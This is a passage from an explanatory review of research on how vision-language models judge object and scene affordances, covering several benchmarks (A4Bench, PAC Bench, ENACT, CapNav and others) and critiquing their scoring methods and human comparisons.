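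*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of objects. The researchers took 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object mentioned in it, and asked three people to judge each pair for 15 actions, such as grasping, sitting on and looking through. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 41%, and random answers scored 18%. Three people without special training judged about 88% of a sample correctly.

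The scoring makes this gap hard to interpret. As Adak and colleagues describe it, a model got credit for a possible action only if it ranked that action above every impossible one. A model that answers only yes or no would therefore lose credit for all the possible actions with an object after a single wrong "yes". FLAN-T5-large, a small model, scored 6%, well below what random answers would score, so it probably had trouble with the format as well as with the objects.

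All these language models are several generations old. Their scores show how well the approach worked by 2024, and later models may do much better on the same stories.

### What exact match measures

Scores were low on A4Bench, a set of 2,000 picture questions described in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). ("MLLM" stands for "multimodal large language model", which here means much the same as VLM.) They were low even though a picture should give a VLM a better chance, since it can look at the object as well as read about it. Of the questions, 1,282 are about lasting properties such as shape and material. The other 718 are about misleading objects, such as a pillow that looks like a fire hydrant, and about affordances that depend on time, culture or the person. For example, concrete does not afford walking until it has set, and a stroller seats an infant but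 not an adult.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Pro did best, with 18.05% exact matches. Human participants scored between 81.25% and 85.34%.

Most of the questions have several options, and neither the models nor the people knew how many were right. An answer is an exact match only if it includes all the right options and none of the wrong ones, so small differences in accuracy on single options become large differences in exact matches. Someone who judges each of five options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets an exact match 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. With 60% accuracy on each option, this falls to 8%, and with 97% it rises to 86%.

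Gemini judged about 60% of the individual options correctly, compared with 52% for random answers and 90 to 93% for people. Its main error was leaving out correct options. It chose only 39% of the options it should have chosen, while random answers included 58% of them. The options it did choose were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for random answers. This may mean that it misinterpreted how many options it was supposed to give. The human participants saw sample questions beforehand to make sure they understood the format, and the models did not.

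The way Wang and colleagues wrote the questions also lowered the models' scores. People and models took turns revising each question until a model got it wrong. This is a reasonable way to make a test difficult, but because it selects questions that models fail and not questions that people fail, it accounts for part of the gap between human and model scores.

The questions about misleading objects are the most relevant, because many of them involve false affordances. Random answers got 45% of them right, the best model (DeepSeek-VL2) got 69.5%, and people got 84 to 87%. The models were much closer to people on these questions than they were overall. The published percentages imply that there were 187 such questions, and that Gemini's answers to them made up 126 of its 361 exact matches. It got about 13% of the other 1,813 questions right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the models on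 person-specific questions, at 12.3%, but was at chance on misleading objects.

All 17 models came out in or before spring 2025, so the 18% reflects how models of that time answered in this format and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Properties, constraints and the order of events

In *PAC Bench*, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake tested about 17 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. They used separate questions about what an object is like, what it is for and what prevents a given action, which helps show why a robot might fail. The property questions are multiple-choice, for example about whether an object is hard or sealed. For affordances, a model has to list what an object is good for. The constraint questions are about what might prevent a proposed action, such as stacking one object on another. For one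 photograph from a humanoid robot, the right answer is that food won't stay on the plate because the plate is upside down.

Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on properties, at 49.4%. Llama 4 Scout named at least one of the listed affordances 40.9% of the time, and almost no model ever named them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on constraints in simulated scenes, with 25.8%.

The affordance scores are the least informative of the three. For each of 115 kinds of object, one annotator listed up to three common uses. A model that named other real uses got no credit for them, so the near-zero scores for complete lists partly measure agreement with that annotator. The averages are also fragile, because they give equal weight to each of 14 categories of object and three sets of robot images. Every model scored either 0 or 100% in two of the categories, adhesives and instruments, which may each contain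 only one object. If so, each of those objects is worth almost six points of a model's average.

The constraint questions come closer to testing affordances, because the answer depends on the scene. In one group, the robot has to pick up a block that may be supporting another. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine of ten scenes right from the front but only three from the robot's viewpoint. Moving the camera doesn't change what the robot can do, so either the second view hid something important or the model relied too much on how the scene looked. Gundawar and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't perform well when the view changes, though the result comes from only ten scenes.

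Some scores are too low for ignorance to explain. Qwen 3 got 0% on all six properties reported for the robot images, although random guessing among three to five options would get 20 to 33%. GPT-4.1 Mini got 0% on every simulated constraint but scored highest on the real photographs, at up to 24.5%. A model that gives unreadable answers, or never receives the image, would produce zeros like these. These zeros should not count as evidence about affordances until someone has checked the models' answers.

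In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow the effects of actions. They took recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities and split them at the moments when something changed, such as a fridge opening or a hand letting go of a tomato. In about half of the 8,972 questions, the model gets the first image, the actions in order and the later images shuffled, and has to put the images in order. In the rest, it gets the images in order and has to put the shuffled actions in order.

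The study tested 30 models. In questions with three images, GPT-5 put 84.6% of neighbouring images in an order that fitted the actions. With ten images, this fell to 46.9%. Its scores for sorting actions were somewhat higher, at 86.3% and 55.3%. People scored between 92% and 98% at every length.

The models' scores fell partly because longer questions are harder to guess. With three images, only two need sorting, so a guess is right half the time, whereas nine images can be sorted into 362,880 orders. But people's scores did not fall, so the longer questions were still answerable. The models apparently lost track of what had changed. They also did better with right-handed actions, and GPT-5 mini got worse when the camera's position or lens differed from human vision. This matters for robots, whose cameras may be on a wrist or close to the floor.

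Wang and colleagues say that the task requires models to recognise affordances. If so, it tests only the easiest kind, because the questions include only actions in which the robot succeeded. A model never has to notice that a door is locked or that a shelf is too high. It can answer some questions by knowing that a fridge is usually opened before food goes into it, which text describes well. ENACT is better evidence about memory for events than about false or hidden affordances.

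### Using objects for unusual purposes

The closest recent counterpart to Mike's newspaper is a set of 333 picture tasks published in May 2026. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) give models a scene and a problem that calls for an unusual use of something in it, such as cutting the tape on a box with the serrated edge of a key. A model can zoom in on any object, then on any of its parts, and must choose which object and part to use. Some of the wrong objects have a similar part that lacks a property the task requires, so a rough idea of what might work is not enough.

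GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 43.5% of the tasks, but both the right object and the right part in only 19.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, had the highest score among models without special training, at 24.0%. Models in 2026 could often find a plausible tool but were much worse at identifying which part of it to use.

When GPT-5.4 named the right part, it had zoomed in on that part only 42% of the time. In the other cases it must have relied on the view of the whole scene or object, on the names, or on a guess. Qwen3-VL-32B always looked at the right part before naming it, but when it chose the wrong object, it had still looked at the right one 75% of the time.

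Qian and colleagues found that models did no better when the required use was more common. Models that simply matched objects with their familiar uses should have improved. The researchers suggest that when a use is common, more objects in the scene look suitable, so the model has more plausible answers to choose between. In line with this, models did worse when the wrong objects had affordances similar to the right one's.

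Qian and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, first on examples of systematic searching and then on pairs of answers, one based on visible evidence and the other fluent but unsupported. Its score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, and the number of steps it needed per task fell from 19 to about 6. No scene, object or part appeared in both the training and the test tasks, so the model hadn't memorised the answers. But both sets of tasks came from the same database of parts and properties, so the model may have learned what that database tends to count as a good answer.

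The database is also the main reason to be cautious about the low scores. Qian and colleagues took the correct answers from it and generated the pictures with AI, so no one tested the answers on real objects, for example by trying to cut tape. Only one combination of object and part counts as correct in the main score, although a real room often offers several solutions. Models in this test also can't give an object partial credit, as Glenberg and Robertson's students could when judging whether a newspaper would keep out the wind.

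### When the name gives the answer

A model could answer many of the questions in these tests from the object's name. Adak and colleagues found clear cases of this among the errors of two older models, BART and RoBERTa. The top prediction for "table salt" was sitting on it, and for "the window sill" it was looking through it. The models seem to have relied on the words "table" and "window". The same answers would have been correct for a table and a window, so the test would not have exposed the problem.

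PAC Bench includes the name of the object in its affordance questions, and it sets the answers for each kind of object rather than for the individual object in the picture. Every chair is counted as affording sitting, climbing and putting things on, whatever state it is in, so a model could answer these questions without seeing the picture.

A4Bench replaces the object's name with "this object", but a model that recognises the object can supply the name itself and answer from what it has read. One picture shows a compass, and the options include finding directions, measuring time, navigating in the wilderness, drawing circles and working by the Earth's magnetic field. Drawing circles is a tempting wrong answer only because "compass" is also the name of a drawing instrument. The question tests whether the model knows what a compass is, rather than whether it notices if the pictured one has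 a needle.

Glenberg and Robertson's tiles suggest a better method: making the same name go with both answers. In PAC Bench's chair example, the original question is what a chair affords, and "sitting" is correct for every picture. A tester could instead mark an object in a photograph and ask, "Could an average adult sit on this, just as it is?" The photographs would come in pairs.

| Name of the object | Picture where the answer is yes | Picture where the answer is no |
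|---|---|---|
| Chair | A sound kitchen chair with space around it | The same chair with a front leg missing |
| Garden wall | A knee-high wall with a flat top | The same wall with broken glass set into the top |
| Crate | An upturned wooden crate | The same crate with its slats rotted through |
| Cardboard box | A box packed tightly with books | The same box, empty |

A model that judges only by an object's name must give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so its d′ is zero. If it answers yes for chairs and walls and no for crates and boxes, it gets four of the eight right, the score expected from guessing.

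A model could still score well on this version by rejecting anything that looks damaged or dangerous, because the unsuitable object looks that way in three of the four pairs. The tester should add a chair with a broken backrest, which an adult can still sit on, and an undamaged doll's-house chair, shown next to a coin for scale, which is too small for any adult. They should find the correct answers by trying the objects out, or by loading them with a suitable weight if a person might get hurt.

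The tester can also ask the same questions without the pictures. Scores should then fall to chance, and if they don't, something in the wording reveals the answers. Using new photographs ensures that the model hasn't seen the items in training, at least until someone publishes them. A simulator can generate new questions in large numbers. Wang and colleagues estimate that ENACT's method can produce up to millions from a single recording.

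To check for problems with the format, the tester can mix in easy questions that need the same kind of reply, such as whether the marked object is indoors. If a model gets these wrong too, its errors about sitting may come entirely from the format.

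## Comparing models' scene descriptions with people's

A test with fixed options, such as A4Bench, needs someone to decide beforehand which answers are correct. For many questions about a scene, nobody can list all the correct answers in advance. Ten people explaining how to walk through a church will give different directions, most of which will work. A researcher can still collect people's answers and measure whether a model's answer differs from them more than they differ from one another.

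In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 VLMs and more than 2,000 people described the same 40 photographs of real places. The researchers had not released the photographs before, so the models could not have been trained on them. The 15 tasks fell into five groups: general knowledge, emotional responses, sensory experience, predictions about what would happen next, and affordances. In the three affordance tasks, participants described what a person could do in the scene, how to walk through it and where to sit. For the walking task, they had to imagine a blind person standing next to them and give directions in one to three sentences.

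### A distance calibrated on people

The study used encoders, programs that turn a whole text into a list of numbers called an embedding, much as LSA does for single words. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a larger distance means the texts are less similar.

A raw distance of, say, 0.40 between a model and a person means little by itself, because two people describing the same photograph also differ. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore rescaled it into a human-calibrated cosine distance (HCD):

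HCD = (d − LB) / (UB − LB)

- d is the median cosine distance between the model's description and the people's descriptions of the same photograph.
- LB, the lower bound, is how far a person typically is from other people. The researchers left out one person at a time and measured the distance from that person's description to the average of the rest.
- UB, the upper bound, is how far a description is from descriptions of the wrong photograph. The researchers measured the distance from people's descriptions of one photograph to the average description of every other photograph, and took the value that only 5% of these distances exceed.

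Suppose d is 0.40, LB is 0.30 and UB is 0.80. Then HCD is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, so the model is a fifth of the way from sounding like another person who saw the same picture to sounding like someone who saw a different one. A score of 0 means the model is as close to people as they are to one another. The score is negative if the model stays closer to the average answer than most individuals do, and above 1 if its answer is further from people's answers than a description of a different picture would be.

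The denominator of HCD shrinks when people say much the same thing about every photograph. In such a task, UB might be only 0.50, and the same d of 0.40 would then give an HCD of 0.50. A high score can therefore come from uniform human answers as well as from an odd answer by the model. This could matter here, because the human descriptions clustered by task and not by photograph.

### How large the gap was

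The models' affordance descriptions were 0.178 further from people's than their descriptions in the other four groups were on average. This figure combines three ways of instructing the models: the same words people received, a VLM-generated prompt, and a prompt optimised using GPT-4o. We can calculate the gap for each from the published coefficients.

| Instructions given to the models | Gap between affordances and the other groups |
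|---|---|
| The same as people received | about 0.11 |
| Generated by a VLM | about 0.18 |
| Optimised with GPT-4o | about 0.24 |

The gap widened because the other tasks improved. The optimised prompts lowered HCD by 0.27 for sensory experience, 0.23 for emotional responses and 0.18 for predictions, while the affordance scores showed no reliable change. With the instructions people received, sensory tasks were almost as difficult for the models as affordance tasks, scoring 0.163 above general knowledge compared with 0.171 for affordances. Affordances differ from the other tasks in these data mainly because the optimised prompts didn't help, though GPT-4o may simply have been bad at writing prompts for them.

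The study found no reliable improvement on affordances in newer models either, but the evidence for this is weaker. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated how HCD changes with a model's age, where a positive slope means newer models are closer to people. The slope was 0.02 for affordances (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.06) and 0.039 for emotional responses (0.009 to 0.07), which they count as improving. The two intervals mostly overlap, so affordances may have been improving at a similar rate. The newest models in the study were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and extending the result to their successors would require a new test.

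*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) also supports the finding that models come close to people on general knowledge of a scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked models to say in one sentence what was happening in 200 images, half of them film scenes of complicated social situations. The descriptions from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 came close to those that people had voted among the best, and both models did similarly well on 100 images that had never been online.

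Besides affordances, models and people differ in which objects matter most to their descriptions of a scene. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed objects from 307 scenes one at a time with an image editor and measured how much the descriptions changed. They counted the object whose removal changed a description most as the most important. Nineteen models agreed with people about this object in 57 to 65% of scenes, whereas two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. Compared with people, the models depended more on large objects and less on whether a person was present.

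### Six explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues tested six possible reasons for the affordance gap, two of which were quick to check. Long prompts might have left some models too little room to answer, but the affordance prompts were no longer than the others. The models might also have been more uncertain about affordances, so the researchers counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "seems". Models used these words more than people did overall, but not reliably more on affordances than on other tasks.

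The models might instead have given stock answers. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for these among the negative scores, where a model stays closer to the human average than individual people do. Only 13.8% of affordance scores were negative, compared with 14.0% for general knowledge and 37 to 55% for the other groups, and they concluded that generic answers were not the cause. This check can only detect stock answers that resemble what people say. If a model replied to every photograph that one could sit on the nearest chair, it would still get a positive score for a photograph where most people chose the steps.

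To test whether the models failed to see the layout, one of the researchers wrote a description of each photograph that included distances and directions. The description of a large church put the altar about 25 metres ahead, up two shallow steps, with seating 5 to 10 metres away on either side. Six models, the newest from each family, did the walking and sitting tasks from this text without the photograph. Their average HCD rose from 0.16 to 0.22. A new group of 800 people did the same tasks from the same text and averaged 0.11. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the text contained enough information for people, that the models couldn't use it, and that poor vision was therefore not the problem.

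The two tasks give different results, though. The table shows how much HCD rose when the text replaced the photograph, with people who saw the photographs set at zero. The models' figures are calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Sitting | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Six VLMs | about 0.13 | about 0 |

The sitting task supports the researchers' conclusion, since people lost little by reading descriptions instead of looking at photographs, while the models lost a good deal. In the walking task, however, people's answers changed considerably and the models' hardly changed, which we would not expect if only people could use the text. Averaged over both tasks, the models scored 0.11 above people when both read the text, compared with a gap of 0.16 when both had photographs, so poor vision may explain part of the gap.

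The starting score of 0.16 is also surprisingly low. Under the same instructions, the first experiment's results imply an HCD of about 0.34 for affordance tasks, averaged over all 18 models and all three tasks. One explanation is that these six models were better than the rest, which would count against the claim that newer models are no better. The other is that much of the deficit came from the remaining task, saying what one could do in the scene. In that case, the gap would be largely about which actions come to mind, and less about finding a seat or a route.

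The fifth explanation was that models don't place themselves in the scene. The researchers added "You are standing where the camera is, facing into the scene" to the prompt. Models may need to be told whose viewpoint to take, but this sentence brought their descriptions only 0.007 closer to people's, compared with a gap of 0.178. Rosenberg and colleagues report a larger benefit for sitting than for walking. The added sentence also reduced the number of answers scoring above 1.

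Finally, the captions that models learn from might contain little about affordances. The researchers searched two collections of 12 million captioned images each, one from across the web and one from Reddit, for 40 words connected with affordances and 40 equally common words connected with emotion. The emotion words made up 52% and 56% of the matches, so affordance words were only slightly rarer. The larger difference was in how the words were used. On WikiHow, a website of practical instructions, sentences containing affordance words were over 90 percentage points more likely than captions containing them to address the reader as "you". Captions often included phrases like "path through the forest" but rarely told the reader to take the path.

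Instructions naturally address the reader, so this contrast partly reflects the choice of WikiHow. VLMs also contain language models trained on a lot of text besides captions, and instructions are common on the web. The finding shows that captions seldom connect a scene to someone who might act in it, but not that this causes the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves doubt that it is the only cause.

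### The obvious left unsaid, or a missing body

The study ends with two accounts, which it presents as compatible. One comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers normally say as much as their listeners need and no more. Everyone can see that a park bench would hold an adult, so a caption will mention the sunshine or the dog. If people leave out the obvious, a model trained on their writing will lack the knowledge that people find easiest.

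Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found omissions of this kind in other areas. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of web images, actually express a spatial relation such as "left of", and that equally few mention what is absent from the picture. Models that match images to captions barely improved at spatial relations when they were made larger or trained on more web captions. Changing the instructions given to caption writers greatly reduced the omissions. When people captioned 100 photographs without specific instructions to include these details, 2 captions contained negation and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for both, the counts rose to 52 and 44.

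Supplying the missing kind of data helped modestly. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on extra examples that included a lot of counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. They didn't test affordances, but their results on spatial relations are relevant. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, commercial models from 2024, scored 91.5% and 98.5%. Their developers haven't published the training data, so we don't know how the models learned this, but the rarity of spatial relations in captions was evidently not a permanent obstacle.

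On the other account, people get this knowledge by moving about in three dimensions, so it was never in the text or the photographs. Rosenberg and colleagues base this on Gibson's idea that movement reveals invariants. They also cite evidence that real objects produce different brain responses from pictures of them, and that infants learn about objects' shapes by turning them and moving around them. The answers from people who did the tasks from text alone fit this account well. They were fairly close to the answers from people who had seen the photographs, perhaps because a lifetime of walking and sitting let them fill in what the text left out.

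The sensory tasks are harder to reconcile with the view that the affordance gap comes from lacking a body. A model has never felt cold stone or smelled incense, so on that view questions about sensory experience should be just as difficult. At first they were, but the optimised prompts removed most of the difference. Models had evidently learned from text how people talk about sensations, and needed only the right prompt to reproduce it. The view therefore has to explain why better prompts helped so much on the sensory tasks but left the affordance gap. One possible answer is that people write about smells and textures because these are worth remarking on, and seldom write that a floor can be walked on. But that answer relies on Grice's account.

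The two accounts predict different results from an experiment that none of these studies has run. Researchers could ask thousands of people to write down what they could do in ordinary photographs, including everything too obvious to mention, then train a VLM on the answers and test it on new scenes. The gap should close if people merely leave the knowledge unsaid, but most of it should remain if the knowledge can't be put into words and pictures. In that case, training on movement through real or simulated rooms should narrow the gap more. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a smaller version of the experiment, in which the added training text addresses someone who will act in the scene.

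### Likeness is not correctness

HCD measures how far a model's descriptions are from people's, but the analysis above treats it as a measure of how well the model understands affordances. Suppose a photograph shows a bench and a low wall, and nearly everyone names the bench as the place to sit. A model that recommends the wall scores badly even though the wall is a real place to sit, while one that recommends the bench scores well even if the bench has a broken leg that people overlooked. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the models' affordance answers as "confidently wrong", but their measure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unusual ones.

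It may even miss a direct contradiction. One of their encoders was MPNet, which Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested on sentences about climate in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". An encoder like this could easily place "you can sit on the bench" close to "you cannot sit on the bench", although the two make opposite claims about what the bench affords.

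Length may also have distorted the scores, since the models wrote 56 words on average and people wrote 14. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same online comments to different lengths and found that longer texts scored as more similar with some encoders, regardless of topic, but that length barely affected MPNet. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that description length didn't differ reliably between groups of tasks. Length therefore probably doesn't explain why affordances stood out, though it could have shifted the scores overall.

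The study also used only forty photographs, too few to include many kinds of seat, staircase and doorway, and three tasks, which can't represent everything a body can do. The follow-up tests with text and viewpoint used only six models and two of the tasks. Within these limits, the study gives good evidence that VLMs up to 2025 differed more from people in how they described possible actions than in how they described most other aspects of a scene. It gives much weaker evidence that they misjudged those actions. According to the study, models might also represent affordances without expressing them, which only measurements inside a model could reveal.

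Wen and colleagues' image editing could make descriptions more informative by producing pairs of photographs like those of the intact and broken chairs. If a barrier blocks the path in the second photograph, the model's directions should change, regardless of the words people used.

### Telling the model who is looking

Descriptions can also be compared by keeping the photograph the same and changing what the model is told about the viewer. In *Context-Dependent Affordance Computation in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) had two models describe what scenes offered to seven different characters, such as a chef and a security guard. He compared the answers by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words two answers share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The average was 0.095, and he initially concluded that over 90% of a model's description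 depended on the context.

In September 2026 Farzulla revised the paper and withdrew this conclusion. His program had kept 363 empty answers and treated them as sharing no words with the others. The original prompts had also asked the characters different questions, for instance about cooking or security, so the answers would have differed even if the character had no influence. He also withdrew the "Culinary Manifold", a pattern he had found in the chef's answers, because the empty answers had helped create it.

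The revised paper adds a better-controlled experiment. Farzulla gave two models 48 photographs and asked them to answer as an adult observer, a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user. Each answer had to name three visible objects and give one physically plausible use for each. Farzulla also worded the question in two ways and repeated every request with a different random seed, which shows how much a model's answers vary when the substance of the request stays the same. The table gives average cosine distances between answers for the 37 and 32 photographs with a complete set of valid replies.

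| What differed between the two answers | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| The role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| The wording of the question | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Only the random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| The photograph | 0.861 | 0.859 |

For Qwen, changing the role affected the answers about as much as rewording the question. The role's effect was larger by 0.015, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. For LLaVA, changing the role affected the answers less than rewording the question or repeating it. Both models are small, and larger ones may respond more to a role. The experiment mainly shows that a change in a model's answer should be compared with how much the answer changes when the question is reworded or repeated.

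Even a large effect could come from a model that perceives affordances or from one that only describes them. Suppose a model recommends the steps to an adult observer and the ramp to a wheelchair user. It may have detected that a wheelchair can't get up the steps and that the ramp is wide and shallow enough. Or it may have learned only that texts about wheelchair users mention ramps, in which case it would give the same answer here but would also recommend a ramp that was far too steep.

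A small effect is equally hard to interpret, because most of these roles shouldn't change what actions are possible. A chef and a security professional have similar bodies but different interests. As with Gibson's postbox, the kitchen knife affords cutting to both, whether or not they want to cut anything. Only the wheelchair user differs in which actions they can perform, but the averages combine all the roles. The instructions also allowed models to give an ordinary use when the role suggested nothing special, so a model could correctly tell all four characters that a cup is for drinking.

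Farzulla does not claim that the listed uses were feasible, since nobody checked them. He proposes that a future study mark one object, ask the same question about it each time, and judge the answers against an explicit account of what the person can do.

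## Changing the body while the scene stays the same

Farzulla asks for an explicit account of a body, which can be as simple as a width. A robot 45 cm wide fits through a doorway 60 cm wide, but one 70 cm wide does not. If a tester shows a model the same photograph of this doorway each time and changes only the robot's width, the correct answer changes, so general facts about doorways are not enough to answer correctly. Of the tests given to models, this is the closest to Warren's stair experiments.

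People whose bodies become wider can quickly adjust their judgements of which openings they could pass through, according to *Owning an Overweight or Underweight Body*. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, found that people also adjust to a body they only imagine. They asked participants which of 24 objects afforded each of 14 actions, such as grasping and sitting, and compared the answers between neighbouring size groups. Neighbouring groups mostly got similar answers, but the answers for objects averaging 77 cm across had almost nothing in common with those for the next group up, which averaged 146 cm. This division fell near the size of a human body, and people mostly chose hand actions for objects below it and whole-body actions for objects above it. When other participants imagined being as small as a cat, the division moved to smaller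 objects. It seemed to move to larger objects when people imagined being as large as an elephant, but that shift was not statistically reliable.

GPT-4, which received only the objects' names, showed a division in the same place as ordinary participants, but a weaker one. Feng and colleagues did not prompt it to answer for a different body, so their result shows which body its answers reflect when the prompt doesn't specify one. A human-sized default suits most questions people ask, but it is wrong for a robot vacuum cleaner.

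### Bodies that differ in kind

The easiest change to describe is a change in what a body can do at all, because a sentence such as "it cannot use stairs" conveys it without measurements. *NaviTrace* (Windecker, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested eight VLMs on 1,000 photographs with instructions such as "Go to the red car". The models had to mark, as a series of points on each photograph, the route that a pedestrian, a four-legged robot, a wheeled delivery robot or a cyclist should take. A line straight up the middle of the picture scores 0, and a perfect match with an expert's route scores 100. People scored 75, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 34. No model did markedly better with one body than with another.

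This doesn't mean that the models took the body into account. They had trouble finding the goal in the picture, and Gemini's score rose to 57 when the researchers told it where the start and the goal were. Windecker and colleagues suspect that this general weakness hides any differences between bodies. The average score for each body also doesn't show whether a model redrew its route when a wheeled robot replaced the pedestrian at the foot of a staircase. The prompt stated that wheeled robots cannot use stairs, so the model only had to recognise the stairs and follow the rule. Even so, OpenAI's o3 often explained correctly which path to take and then drew a line somewhere else.

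In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) varied what the body could do to objects. They described six small cylindrical robots, each with one ability such as scooping, pushing or cutting, and a humanoid with "the same capabilities as a human". GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 then listed the objects in each image that a given robot could act on. The models' most common mistake was to leave out actions that were possible. For the humanoid, the scoring partly explains this, because the models often proposed throwing or squeezing an object when the expected answer was pushing it. The models identified far more of the pushable objects when the description mentioned a mechanism for pushing.

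One robot led to the opposite mistake. It could lift things only by getting underneath them, but GPT-5 and Claude listed objects lying on the ground, which are false affordances for that body. Only one kind of object in the whole collection was actually liftable, so there is little evidence on whether the models could recognise a liftable object when they saw one. They had many chances to name one wrongly, though, and often did. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, and the models also offered it golf balls and screwdrivers. (A screwdriver often has a plastic handle, so some of these answers may be less foolish than they look.)

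### Five bodies in the same building

*CapNav* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added measurements to such descriptions. It used 45 scans of real indoor spaces and 473 questions about getting from one place to another, such as from a sofa on one floor to a sofa on the next. It asked each question about an adult with no motor disability, a wheelchair user, a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a sweeping robot, for a total of 2,365 questions. The model receives a video tour of the building, a list of its rooms and other areas, and a profile giving the body's dimensions, the highest obstacle it can cross, and whether it can open doors and use lifts. The humanoid, for instance, is 90 cm wide, wider than many indoor doorways.

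Annotators established the correct answers by steering a three-dimensional shape of each body through the scan and checking where it had room to pass and turn, which is close to attempting the trip. The model has to decide whether the trip is possible and list the places along the way. If it decides the trip is impossible, it also has to explain what blocks the body. Its score combines four measures, each between 0 and 1.

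- Feasibility is an F1 score, which combines precision (the proportion of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the proportion of possible trips that it calls possible). With precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR/(P + R).
- Path validity is the proportion of routes that run from the right start to the right end through places that really are connected.
- Route traversability is the proportion of the steps along a route that the body can actually manage.
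- Reasoning validity is the proportion of refusals for which the model gives the right reason. A language model does this marking, and it agreed with people in 89% of 300 cases.

The overall score is the average of the four. A program that wandered at random through the building scored 0.29. Four people averaged 0.61, and the best of them scored 0.75. Four of the 13 VLMs scored above the human average: Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.67), GPT-5-pro (0.66), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.64) and Doubao-Seed-1.6 (0.62). The averages in the table are calculated from the published scores for every model and setting.

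| Body | Trips it can make | Average of all models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100% | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged robot | 97% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Sweeping robot | 57% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Wheelchair user | 48% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Humanoid robot | 22% | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Su and colleagues conclude that models get worse as bodies become more limited. Part of the decline comes from F1 itself, which tends to fall when fewer trips are possible. A model that answered yes to every question would have an F1 of 1.00 for the adult and 0.36 for the humanoid. A model that distinguished possible from impossible trips equally well for both bodies, with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, would still drop from 0.91 to 0.70. Reporting hit and false-alarm rates for each body would have allowed a fairer comparison.

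The four-legged robot's scores need a different explanation, because it can make nearly all the trips that the adult can. The models may have been too quick to reject trips for the robot, since its profile rules out opening doors and the models often reported obstacles that weren't there, including closed doors. The marking of explanations may have widened the gap, because a model that rejects a possible trip cannot give a correct reason for doing so. Explanations make up a quarter of the score, so Gemini must have earned some of those points to reach 0.86 with the adult, but a few wrong rejections could have lost it nearly all of them with the robot.

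For most models, the yes-or-no answers don't establish that the model used the profile. If we pool the questions about all five bodies, always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.79. GPT-5-pro (0.87) and the two Gemini models (0.84 each) clearly beat this, but most others scored between 0.73 and 0.80.

Su and colleagues examined 1,500 answers and found 659 with impossible routes, such as a step between two rooms that don't adjoin. Another 418 contained imaginary obstacles, and 191 overlooked a real lack of space. Only 10 contradicted the profile of the user's body, so the mistakes were mainly about the building. The models recognised stairs and raised door sills much more often than narrow passages or a lack of turning room, which have to be judged relative to the person using the space.

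Turning room is harder to define than width, and only 28 of the questions involved it. In Shavit's parking example, the car could keep only about 17 cm clear with one switch between forward and reverse, but at least 28 cm with two. A wheelchair user may likewise be able to get around a corner with several small corrections but not in one movement. A question about turning therefore has to specify how many corrections are allowed.

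Su and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on a larger set of such questions. Its overall score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 and its answers mentioned dimensions more often, but it began to reject narrow passages that were wide enough. The model may have become more cautious without getting better at judging widths.

The human average needs as much caution as the models' scores, because it comes from 80 answers by four people, who had to reconstruct a building from a video and list its rooms in the models' format. Each model's published score is the best of up to four settings for the number of video frames. Passing the human average here is therefore very different from matching Warren's climbers, who judged real steps for their own legs. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

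### Stairs near a stated limit

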